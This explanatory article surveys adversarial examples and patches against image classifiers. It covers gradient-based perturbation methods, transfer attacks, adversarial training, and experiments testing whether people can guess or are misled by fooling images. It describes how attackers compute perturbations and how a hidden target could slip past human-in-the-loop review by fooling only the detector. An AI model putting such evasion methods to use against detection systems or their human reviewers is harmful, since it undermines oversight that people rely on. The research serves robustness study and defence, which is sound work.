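# Human and neural network susceptibility to adversarial examples and patches

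## What adversarial images and patches are, and how a person could fail against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images. A neural network learns to classify images by adjusting millions of weights on labelled examples. It may classify a photograph correctly but misclassify an altered copy, often with high confidence, while a person sees the same thing in both. In a typical pair published by the University of Iowa (2026), a network classified a photograph of a giant panda as a bubble after researchers added noise to it.

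Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, and nobody has found a fix since. It matters most when an opponent has a reason to deceive the machine, such as software that searches aerial photographs for vehicles. One common safeguard is a human in the loop, which means that a person must review or approve the machine's output before anyone acts on it. This safeguard assumes that people do not share the machine's visual errors and will therefore catch them.

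### Perturbations, patches and transfer

The change that an attacker adds to an image is called the perturbation. It usually alters every pixel slightly, and its size, written ε, is the most any pixel value may change on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At ε = 8, a common setting in tests, people often cannot see it. But the definition of an adversarial example does not require the perturbation to be invisible, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They add that it does not require the model to disagree with people either. Either requirement would make adversarial examples for people impossible by definition.

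The definition requires a mistake, which has to be judged against some standard. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people gave the clean image, assuming that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three formal versions of the definition, in which the model's new answer must differ from its old answer, from the true label of the altered image, or from the true label of the original. The three nearly coincide for small perturbations but diverge once an alteration is big enough to change what the picture shows. It is then not obvious whether the attacker has fooled the viewer or simply made a different picture.

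An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that covers part of a scene or object and makes a model misread it. The attacker can use any colours within the patch. Tom Brown and colleagues made a well-known one that causes classifiers to label an image "toaster", and they optimised it over several viewpoints so that it would still work when the camera position changed. Elsayed and colleagues reprint the patch and remark that it looks somewhat like a toaster to people too. People can easily see such a patch on a kitchen table, but whether they would notice one on a vehicle photographed from the air needs to be tested.

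In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model completely, including all its weights. An attacker without that knowledge can still build the attack on another model and try it on the target. Researchers call it transfer when this works, and it often does, even between networks with different designs and training images. Attackers can improve their odds by making an image that fools several models at once, because such an image is more likely to fool another.

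### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Suppose the attacker has a network and a photograph of a cat, and wants the network to classify the photograph as "dog". The network computes a probability for every class from the pixel values. Training uses backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects the error, and the attacker can use it to calculate how each pixel value affects the score for "dog" (the logarithm of its probability). The result is a gradient, which contains one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the score rises as that value rises.

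The attacker now raises every pixel value whose gradient is positive by a small step and lowers every value whose gradient is negative. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and none may leave the range from 0 to 255. Then the attacker feeds the altered image through the network, computes a fresh gradient and steps again, until the answer is "dog". In symbols, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

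−log P(dog | x′), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

A cruder version needs only one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the training loss for the correct label, so the step pushes the image away from the right answer without aiming at any particular wrong one. In a test on handwritten digits, ε was a quarter of the brightness range. This change is visible, but people read such digits without difficulty. A network that misread about 1% of clean digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

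### Why tiny changes add up

A toy model shows why small adversarial changes can work. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker can change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

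With a weight of 0.001 and a maximum change of 8/255, one pixel value can shift the score by only about 0.00003. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise each value whose weight is positive and lower each value whose weight is negative, so that all the shifts add up. Across 150,528 values, the total is 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. If the score is the log-odds of a wrong class against the right one, this shift can reduce the model's confidence in the right class from 91% to 9%.

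If each change keeps its size but gets a random sign, most contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs typically has a magnitude of about √n, which is 388 here, so the score moves by about 0.012. Starting from the same 91%, that is a change of a tenth of a percentage point. The aligned perturbation moves the score about 388 times as far as the random one, although both change every pixel value by the same amount.

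Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, changing each of n inputs by at most ε can move the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The cap on each pixel doesn't depend on n, so an attacker can move the score further on a larger image. Training with random noise did not protect a network in their tests. After training on digits with random changes of the same size, it still misread 86.2% of the gradient-sign images.

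### High dimension as an explanation

The toy score has problems as an account of real networks. Deep networks are not linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that their output bends more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, whereas a purely linear explanation would require the opposite. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed for simple classifiers that robustness to random noise and robustness to attack are distinct. But Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026), point out that almost every classifier, including the best possible one, has a gap between the two, so the factor of 388 cannot by itself explain why networks do so badly.

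They answer by comparing the network with that best possible classifier. In their example, d random points in a d-dimensional space each form their own class. Any two points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates any perturbation up to half that distance. A network fitted to the same points can be made to change its answer by a perturbation whose length stays constant as d grows, so its robustness is only about 1/√d of what is achievable. They attribute this to "feature compression", meaning that the network's decision depends on a small part of what separates the classes, and an attacker needs to alter only that part.

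The theorems concern structured, artificial data. In small linear networks with twelve inputs, an attack needed on average 0.36 of the perturbation that the optimal classifier would tolerate, close to the predicted 0.33. For five handwritten sevens that the attack turned into ones, the simplest form of the prediction was less than half the measured value in four cases. A refined form, averaged along the whole path from seven to one, was close in four of the five.

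Neural networks can be fragile even before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) considers convolutional networks, a standard type for images, with random weights. It proves that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step flips the network's answer. The step moves the image x a distance on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 color picture, that changes each value by about 1/388 of its typical size, up to a constant factor. The proof does not cover the popular ReLU units or directly apply to trained networks, but the fragility of these untrained networks cannot come from patterns in training data.

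Two other 2026 papers measure trained networks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated how many dimensions such images fill. For a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they filled over 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, while natural photographs of one class vary along roughly 20. A region that fills nearly all of these dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change can move almost any picture into almost any class. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from each of 100 test images and searched for the nearest point where the network's classification changes, then for the nearest such point in a direction at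 right angles to the first, and so on through 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, and for an ordinary network the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, so an attacker has many perturbations to choose from.

Attacks need less distortion per pixel as image resolution rises, but it is still unclear whether high dimension is the cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found this trend when they trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. According to older theorems, adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions if each class spreads smoothly over the space of possible images. But the team's measurements showed that real image classes occupy a volume that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. With realistic numbers, the theorems' lower bound on the chance of a successful attack falls below zero, which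 makes it uninformative.

### Features that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation, based on the data, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain patterns that predict the class well but that people do not use, and that small changes to an image can flip these patterns. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns them along with features people do use, such as ears and tails.

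Their experiment is still the best argument for the view. They took training images, perturbed each one slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels make no sense, since a clear picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. Only the perturbations connected the images to their new labels, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. This would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns.

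Later work has narrowed the claim but not refuted it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that accuracy on one task is not enough, because a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. Gao and colleagues object that networks remain fragile under strong attack even after training on "robust" features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the supposedly alien patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

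This dispute matters a good deal for human reviewers, because a person might respond, even if only faintly, to a perturbation that contains some real features of a dog. If the perturbation instead exploits a flaw in one network's weights, there is nothing in it for a person to respond to.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacks. At each training step the developer computes a perturbation against the current network, adds it to the image, and trains the network to give the correct label anyway. The developer thus minimises the average of the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, instead of the average loss on clean images. The resulting network is called robust because its answers change less under small perturbations. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error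 on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network still made its remaining mistakes with high confidence. Paiton and colleagues found that it moves the decision boundaries away from ordinary images and flattens them. In the comparison by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, it was the best defence in eleven of twelve combinations of picture set and resolution. Robust networks are still far from immune to attack. One of the strongest that Salvatore and colleagues examined answers correctly under attack on 71.07% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, and even the most robust ones assign to each class a region with far more dimensions than the natural pictures have.

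### Misled, unaware or never shown the image

A person can fail by misidentifying what an adversarial image shows or by not noticing that somebody has tampered with it, and either can happen without the other. Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation of ε = 32, which is large enough to notice on a screen but small enough that a viewer with unlimited time still names the right animal. That viewer notices the perturbation but is not misled. A faint perturbation usually neither misleads a person nor makes them suspicious, so a reviewer can correct the label but does not learn that an opponent is present. The bad case is a reviewer who names the wrong object and notices nothing amiss.

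Both questions assume that a person sees the image. A detector that scans thousands of photographs typically passes on only those in which it reports something. The reviewer therefore sees false positives, where the detector reports a target that isn't there, and may recognise the decoy. But if the detector misses a real target (a false negative), the reviewer typically won't see the photograph, so an attacker who wants to hide may only need to fool the detector.

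### Why the comparison with people is uneven

The panda does not prove that human vision is robust, because people and networks have not been tested in the same way. An attacker can compute a gradient through a network, since every weight is available, but nobody can do that through a brain. With few exceptions, people have been shown images optimised to fool a machine.

Attacks built for one system understate the vulnerability of another. The ordinary digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues misread 89.4% of the attack images computed on itself, but only 40.9% of those computed on its adversarially trained counterpart. A tester who had only the second set would have put the network's error at less than half the true figure. People differ from networks much more than these two networks differ from each other. The eye is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so the retina may not pick up a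 perturbation that depends on fine detail at the edge of the picture. People also move their eyes over a scene, and the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, while the networks in these attacks ran in one direction only. Elsayed and colleagues, whose participants saw each image for a fraction of a second, leave open whether people with unlimited viewing time are fundamentally more robust or just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody yet knows how to build for them.

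Salvatore and colleagues also hedge on this point. They write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, but then make the weaker claim that the perturbations which fool networks do not fool people. If the weaker claim is true, a human reviewer would be useful against an attacker who targets only the network, provided the image reaches the reviewer. An attacker who knows that a person will check the output has a reason to try to fool both.

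## Whether people can guess what a fooled network sees

An attacker can make an image from scratch instead of starting from a photograph. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made patterns this way that a network labelled as familiar objects with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies an image at random and keeps the variants that the network scores higher for a chosen class. Researchers call the results fooling images. One is a pattern of crossed red lines that a network labels "baseball", and others look like coloured television static. Nguyen and his co-authors wrote that such images could be "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

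If people can't make sense of these images, a human reviewer is unlikely to anticipate how a network will fail on them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess a network's answers. They told participants recruited online about a machine that names what is in a picture but sometimes gives surprising answers. The participants then looked at pictures that had produced such answers and guessed what the machine had answered. Every experiment was a forced choice, so participants had to pick one of the offered answers even when they were unsure.

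### Eight guessing experiments

The first experiment used 48 fooling images with some visible structure that AlexNet, a well-known early network, had misclassified. Participants saw each image above two labels, the network's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

But a random label can be easy to reject. Someone looking at a golden blob may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" only because bagels are that colour. Zhou and Firestone ran the experiment again with the network's second choice as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". People agreed with the network less often than before, but still more often than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can pick up "deeper features" of the images than colour. In two further experiments, they showed all 48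 labels at once, asking one group to guess the machine's answer and another to answer the question "What is this?"

The remaining four experiments used other kinds of image:

- **Television static.** Participants saw eight static images together with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and chose the static image that matched.
- **Altered digits.** They saw a handwritten digit that a network had misread after an attack, and guessed which of the nine other digits the network had reported.
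- **Photographs.** They saw ordinary photographs with a small square of noise in the bottom right corner. In one, the noise makes a network classify a subway train as a milk can.
- **3D objects.** They saw three views of a computer-rendered object with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that a network classifies as a power drill.

The table leaves out participants who quit early or spent less than a second per image. The mean agreement comes from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which re-analysed the public data.

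| Images | Answer options | Participants | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74% | 50% |
| same | network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| same | all 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10% | 2% |
| same, "What is this?" | all 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% | 10% | 2% |
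| 8 static images | pick the image that fits a label | 167 | 81% | 100% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | the nine other digits | 164 | 89% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 22 photographs | network's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 3D objects | network's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 78% | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a more reliable guide to machine misclassification than people had imagined. In the preprint, they had written "far more reliable". They think people could help defend networks against adversarial images, though they don't claim that their finding makes the images harmless. Developers could show people candidate attack images when testing a new network. Practice might make people better at the task, since scores in the static experiment rose from trial to trial.

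Zhou and Firestone also conjecture that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class if the added noise is visible, the image still fools the network after changes of angle or scale and also fools other networks, and the target network recognises ordinary pictures about as well as a person does. This would cover most printed patches, since a patch has to survive being photographed, but not faint perturbations spread over a whole picture. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda photograph that a network labels "gibbon", even in a forced choice.

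### What counts as agreement

The high percentages in the table, such as 98%, are the shares of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, not how often they agreed with it. A participant who matched the network on 25 of the 48 images counts the same as one who matched it on all 48.

With 48 labels, the threshold for agreement is even lower, because chance is one match in 48. Zhou and Firestone counted participants with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so the method would report 45% agreement. The real participants reached about 90%, far above chance, but all 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on fewer than half of the images.

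*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), an independent re-analysis, applied a stricter test. It counted participants as above chance only if luck was unlikely to explain their scores, which takes 32 matches out of 48 when there are two labels. By this standard, 81.2% of participants passed in the first experiment, 31.3% when the alternative was the network's second choice, and 15.1% with the digits. A blind guesser would pass at most about one time in forty, so some real agreement remains. With the digits, though, the most common answer was "8", largely regardless of what the network had reported.

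The same re-analysis casts doubt on the practice effect with the static images. All eight were on the screen in every trial, so participants could rule out the ones they had already matched to earlier labels. That could explain the rise, but probably not the whole result, because the fitted line starts at about 23%, nearly twice the chance rate.

Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. Dujmović and colleagues looked at the answers to "What is this?" and found that a majority of people chose the network's label for only one image, which was labeled "chainlink fence" and looks like one. For eight of the 48 images, the network's label was clearly the most popular answer. For most of the others, answers were spread over many labels, and on average the network's label came tenth in popularity. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than chance.

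### One image with two lists of labels

One of the 48 fooling images shows a fluorescent orange curve. AlexNet labels it "volcano", one of 1,000 possible labels, with more than 99% confidence. In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, a participant might have seen this curve above two labels, "volcano" and "computer keyboard". A keyboard is grey and full of rectangles, so the participant would pick "volcano", matching the network's label without having seen a volcano in the picture.

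Dujmović and colleagues showed participants the same image but changed the list of labels to "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange curve. A participant who relied on the pattern's colour and shape would therefore have to guess, because they don't rule out any of these labels.

The experiment used ten of the 48 images and two kinds of answer list, with 100 participants for each kind. When the network's label appeared with three random alternatives, people chose it 49.8% of the time. With three competing alternatives, they chose it 28.5% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference from the 25% expected by chance. Both groups saw the same images and network labels, so at least 21 percentage points of the agreement came from the choice of alternatives.

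A simple model of elimination fits these figures quite well. A participant who rules out two of the three random labels and guesses between the other two will agree with the network 50% of the time. In the two-label experiment, someone who rules out the random label on half of the trials and guesses on the rest will score 75%, and participants scored 74%. Someone who narrows 48 labels down to ten and guesses among those will score 10%, as participants did. Eliminating labels this way does not require recognising the object that the network reports, but it does require the image to share some visible property with that object, so the agreement is not pure chance.

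Zhou and Firestone tried to address this problem by using the network's second choice as a control. But the network assigned almost all the probability to its first choice, so its second choice was not necessarily the label people would find most tempting. Dujmović and colleagues set a harder test by choosing alternatives based on what people see in the image.

### Other images, other attacks

The second experiment by Dujmović and colleagues changed the images and kept the alternative labels random. Nguyen and his co-authors had published five fooling images for each category. A hundred people picked the one that looked most like the category and the one that looked least like it. New participants then saw either the ten best or the ten worst images, with four labels for each. Their agreement with the network was well above the chance level of 25% for the best images and significantly below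 it for the worst, although the network was equally confident in both sets. In their published exchange with reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues report that one image a network labels "tile roof" had 75% agreement when the alternative labels were random, while another image of the same category had about 17%. People had apparently responded to the particular picture rather than to a general notion of a tile roof that they share with the network.

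The next experiment varied the attack method and the training data. Participants chose among ten fixed labels, so chance was 10%. Agreement averaged 26% for images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet photographs. For images made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits, it was 13.5% when the patterns had regular structure and 10.4% when they looked like static. Dujmović and colleagues attribute this small difference to a general preference for answering "0" or "1". Agreement can also vary widely between images. *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), an earlier paper by the same team, reported agreement on structured ImageNet patterns ranging from 5% to 59% depending on the image.

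Agreement fell to chance in the fourth experiment. The team made new static images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient of AlexNet or a later network, ResNet-18, until the network was more than 99% confident of a chosen class. Two hundred participants saw three of these images at a time, next to five photographs of the class, and were asked to pick the one that matched. They performed at chance, one in three, and no single image did significantly better. Zhou and Firestone's static images had produced 29% agreement against a chance rate of 12.5%, but those came from the evolutionary algorithm, and a close look often reveals a small object near the centre. The gradient method produces no such object for people to use as a clue.

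Expecting people to agree with a network might be unfair if other networks don't, so the fifth experiment used 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way with high confidence. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were competing labels. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%. People agreed with each other more often than with the networks.

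The scores near or below chance are not very surprising, because the team chose the competing labels by first asking 20 people what they saw in each image and using the answers as a guide. The alternatives were therefore close to what people had already named. The experiment shows that people often prefer another label to the networks' label, but not that they see no resemblance, and the results with random alternatives suggest that they see some. Because these images transfer between networks, people's preference for other labels counts against a strong reading of the conjecture about visible noise, but a weak resemblance would satisfy the conjecture as Zhou and Firestone worded it.

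### Firestone's reply

The journal *eLife* names Firestone as a reviewer of the critique and published the reviews with Dujmović and colleagues' answers. One reviewer writes as an author of the 2019 paper and is evidently Firestone. He argues that the paper only set out to refute the claim that fooling images are totally unrecognizable, and that above-chance agreement is enough for this. Similarly, he says, if 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, it is false to call the diet totally ineffective, even if nobody has measured how much they lost. He adds that Nguyen, after reading the paper, agreed that calling the images totally unrecognizable might have been an overstatement.

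This limited claim seems right, since the mean is above chance in all eight experiments, including in the critics' own re-analysis. Firestone also points out that 90% looks better, not worse, given that blindfolded participants would reach 45%. He objects that when researchers pick the competing labels by eye, they will naturally find that other people make the same judgments. Dujmović and colleagues concede this danger and do not claim that agreement would fall to chance if people could choose among all 1,000 labels.

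But the 2019 paper claimed more than that the images are somewhat recognizable. It described "surprisingly universal agreement" and suggested that adversarial images share "core visual features" with the objects networks classify them as. Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and his co-authors had claimed only that unrecognizable images can be made, and had noticed that some become recognizable once a viewer knows the label.

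A dispute over one label illustrates the difference. Participants rarely chose "lesser panda" for an image with a red patch in the middle. Firestone suspected that participants did not know the animal by that name and predicted that "red panda" would have scored above chance. The critics answered that such a result would prove their point, because people would be matching the word "red" to the patch's colour.

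Firestone accepts that the gradient-made static images produced no agreement. He attributes this to visual acuity, since the eye may not resolve the pattern that the network uses. If so, the result is little evidence of how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues think acuity can't be the main reason for the general gap between people and networks, because networks also fail when an object has a different colour or appears at an unusual angle, and people can see those changes clearly. Firestone later argued for comparing people and machines under matched conditions. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises his advice as putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on humans, and fitting the task to whoever performs it.

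### Guessing a label without being misled

None of these experiments shows that an attack misleads people. A fooling image has no correct label, so a participant who picks "volcano" for an orange curve has not made a mistake about what is there. The altered digits, photographs and 3D objects do have correct labels, but participants were not offered them. Someone looking at the subway train could choose "milk can" or another wrong label, but not "subway train". Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, and they suggest that a network cannot express this difference because it must always pick a label. Experiments that ask people about the picture, with brief exposure or without a time limit, can test whether a perturbation changes what they take it to show.

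The results could still help a reviewer who knows which few errors are possible to guess the likely one. Zhou and Firestone mention a speed-limit sign with odd marks on its digits, where only a handful of misreadings make sense. Their digit experiment is the closest test of this case, but agreement with the network was only 16%, against 11% by chance. Agreement was much higher for photographs with noise in one corner, at 73% against 50% by chance. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* notes that this noise sometimes contains a small picture of the target object, such as a milk jug. A reviewer who spots a milk jug in the corner of a train photograph has a good clue to what the network will report.

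A reviewer, though, usually sees the machine's label and has to decide whether to trust it. Zhou and Firestone's participants never faced this decision, because they knew in advance that every picture had produced a surprising answer.

There is some reason to think that people are poor at guessing a fooled network's answer without help. According to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, people who find a picture easy to classify will likely expect the machine to classify it correctly too. Shown a barn, they will predict "barn" even when the machine answers "flagpole". *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that people do tend to assume that the machine decides as they do. In that study, example images and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer,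 each helped people catch the machine's errors. The two benefits did not add together when people had both aids.

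## Adversarial images shown to people for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues asked people what a picture showed, unlike the guessing experiments, which asked them to predict a machine's answer. In three of the four conditions, one of the two answers was correct, so a participant who saw an altered cat and pressed the button for "dog" had made a real mistake. The perturbations came entirely from neural networks and made people err more often, but each picture was on the screen for less than a tenth of a second. The preprint was called *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), but the published title changed "Human" to "Time-Limited Humans", which describes the result better.

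### An attack built on ten networks and a model of the eye

The team used ten networks trained on ImageNet as substitutes for the brain and relied on the attack transferring to people. They searched for a perturbation that would make all ten networks classify a given cat as a dog. ImageNet has 120 classes for dog breeds, so they added up each network's probabilities for all of them. They then combined the ten totals with a geometric mean. Because this multiplies the totals together, a single network with a low score for "dog" lowers the combined score. They kept an altered image of a cat or dog for the experiment only if it fooled all ten networks.

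They also put a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. The sharp centre of vision covers only about 5 degrees, and the pictures were 14.2 degrees wide. The layer calculates each point's angle from the centre and uses measurements from macaques to remove detail too fine for the eye to resolve there. The attacker's gradient passes through this layer, so the attack gains nothing from detail that a viewer could not see.

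The team tested which parts of their method mattered by varying them on one photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. The altered cat looked more like a dog when they attacked more networks at once, and less like one when they removed the retinal layer. The photograph was unusually favourable, and they did not use it in the experiment. In a later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong benefit from the retinal layer.

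### Two buttons and four kinds of picture

The 38 participants came from the researchers' own institute but did not work on projects with the team. Each sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and looked at a cross. A picture about 15 cm wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed immediately by ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The participant had more than two seconds to press one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of classes: cat or dog (35 participants), broccoli or cabbage (32), or spider or snake (24). Participants completed between 140 and 950 trials. Before these, they did practice trials in which the pictures stayed up longer and they learned whether they had answered correctly.

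The experiment mixed four kinds of picture:

- **Clean.** An ordinary photograph with its brightness range slightly compressed to leave room for the perturbations. These pictures show how often people err just because the display is short.
- **Adversarial.** The same kind of photograph with a perturbation of ε = 32 towards the other class in the pair, for example from cat to dog.
- **Flipped.** The photograph with its own adversarial perturbation turned upside down before the team added it. The noise has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the animal. If people err only because noise makes a picture harder to see, they should do as badly here as on the adversarial pictures.
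- **False.** A picture of neither class, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of ε = 40 towards one of the two. Both available answers are wrong. If the perturbation only degrades the picture, people should choose the targeted class half of the time.

The false condition has no correct answer, like the forced choices in the guessing experiments, so it can show that a perturbation biases people towards a particular class but not that it misleads them. Only the adversarial condition can show that.

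### Why the team used a short display and masks

People with enough time classify cats and dogs almost perfectly, so a slight influence on their perception might never cause an error. When pictures are shown very briefly, people make mistakes even on unaltered ones, so a small effect can show up as a slightly higher error rate.

The team also wanted to limit feedback in the brain. Signals from the eye first pass through a series of visual areas in one direction (the feedforward sweep). Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and cells within an area also exchange signals. Both are forms of recurrent processing, which the ten networks lacked. If a mask interrupts feedback, the participant's visual system should briefly behave more like a feedforward network, and an attack built on such networks should transfer more easily.

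There is decent evidence that masks interrupt later visual processing. According to *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, single-cell recordings in primates show that a mask suppresses activity in the primary visual cortex after about 100 milliseconds but leaves the earlier response largely intact. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures of 24 everyday objects, with a mask starting either 17 or 600 milliseconds after each picture disappeared. Brain activity in the two conditions began to differ about 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Activity in an area important for recognising objects most resembled a middle layer of a feedforward network with the early mask, and the deepest layer with the late mask. Participants were right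 about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one, where guessing would give 50%.

Masking probably shortens feedback without removing it. Xie and colleagues could tell from the recordings which object a person was looking at, starting about 70 milliseconds after it appeared. If a mask takes equally long to register, the first mask in the 2018 experiment took effect about 130 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when some feedback had already started.

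The theory behind masking is also unsettled. *Beyond core object recognition* describes an older account without feedback, in which signals from the mask travel along a faster channel and disrupt the slower signals from the picture. A third account attributes the effect to inhibition between nearby cells. Masks tend to impair recognition most when it is already difficult. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reports that they impair recognition of partly hidden objects more severely than of objects in plain view. A strong perturbation that breaks up the outline of a cat might make the cat similarly hard to recognize.

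### How networks and people did

The attack transferred well to two networks that the team had not used to build it, one of which was a robust Inception V3. The table combines figures from the paper and from slides for a 2018 talk by Elsayed and colleagues.

| Network | Pair | Correct, clean | Correct, flipped | Correct, adversarial | Adversarial images classified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
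| ResNet V2 50 | cat or dog | 99% | 93% | 8.7% | 87% |
| same | spider or snake | 98% | 91% | 9.4% | 85% |
| same | broccoli or cabbage | 96% | 85% | 13% | 57% |
| Inception V3, robust | cat or dog | 99% | 95% | 6.0% | 89% |
| same | spider or snake | 99% | 92% | 6.9% | 87% |
| same | broccoli or cabbage | 100% | 94% | 17% | 74% |

The last two columns do not add up to 100% because a network could also output a label outside the pair. The flipped perturbation reduced the networks' accuracy somewhat, but it produced the targeted class on at most 1.5% of images, so it was a good control for the networks.

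People's average accuracy was also lowest on the adversarial pictures. Most participants did worse on them than on clean pictures, and most did worse on them than on flipped ones. The difference between adversarial and flipped pictures was significant for cats and dogs and for the vegetables (p < 0.001), but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05), the pair with the fewest participants.

In the false condition, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. This is the best evidence that the perturbation carries some information about the targeted class that human vision can use. Noise that only made an aeroplane harder to see would not make people more likely to choose "dog" over "cat" when the attack had targeted "dog".

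The bias in the false condition was strongest for spiders and snakes, then for the pets, then for the vegetables. People also answered fastest where the bias was strongest. A correlation across three pairs is weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared within the pairs, where the bias was significant in quick answers but not in slow ones. The team think people were more confident when the perturbation worked. Alternatively, quick answers may depend more on the feedforward sweep. *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking* reports that masks don't affect the fastest eye movements towards a target, and cites a similar result for rapid judgments about scenes. The 2018 experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

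When the correct answer was available, people instead took longer over adversarial pictures than over clean or flipped ones, although only two of these comparisons were statistically significant. The team suggest that the perturbation competes with the remaining features of the cat and makes people less sure, whereas in a picture of an aeroplane the perturbation is the only evidence for either answer.

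### The size of the effect, and a second report of the same data

Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper, with 38 participants, is the 2018 experiment reported again, as Veerabadran and colleagues state in their note on the data. It is therefore not a replication, but the 2023 paper does give the size of the effect. Averaged over the three pairs, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones (95% confidence interval).

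For the two test networks, the same comparison using the table gives a loss of 72 to 89 points. The comparison is rough because the networks had more answers to choose from, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Elsayed and colleagues conclude in their slides that people, even with very little time, are much more robust than the models. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found that people and models diverge under both brief and unlimited viewing.

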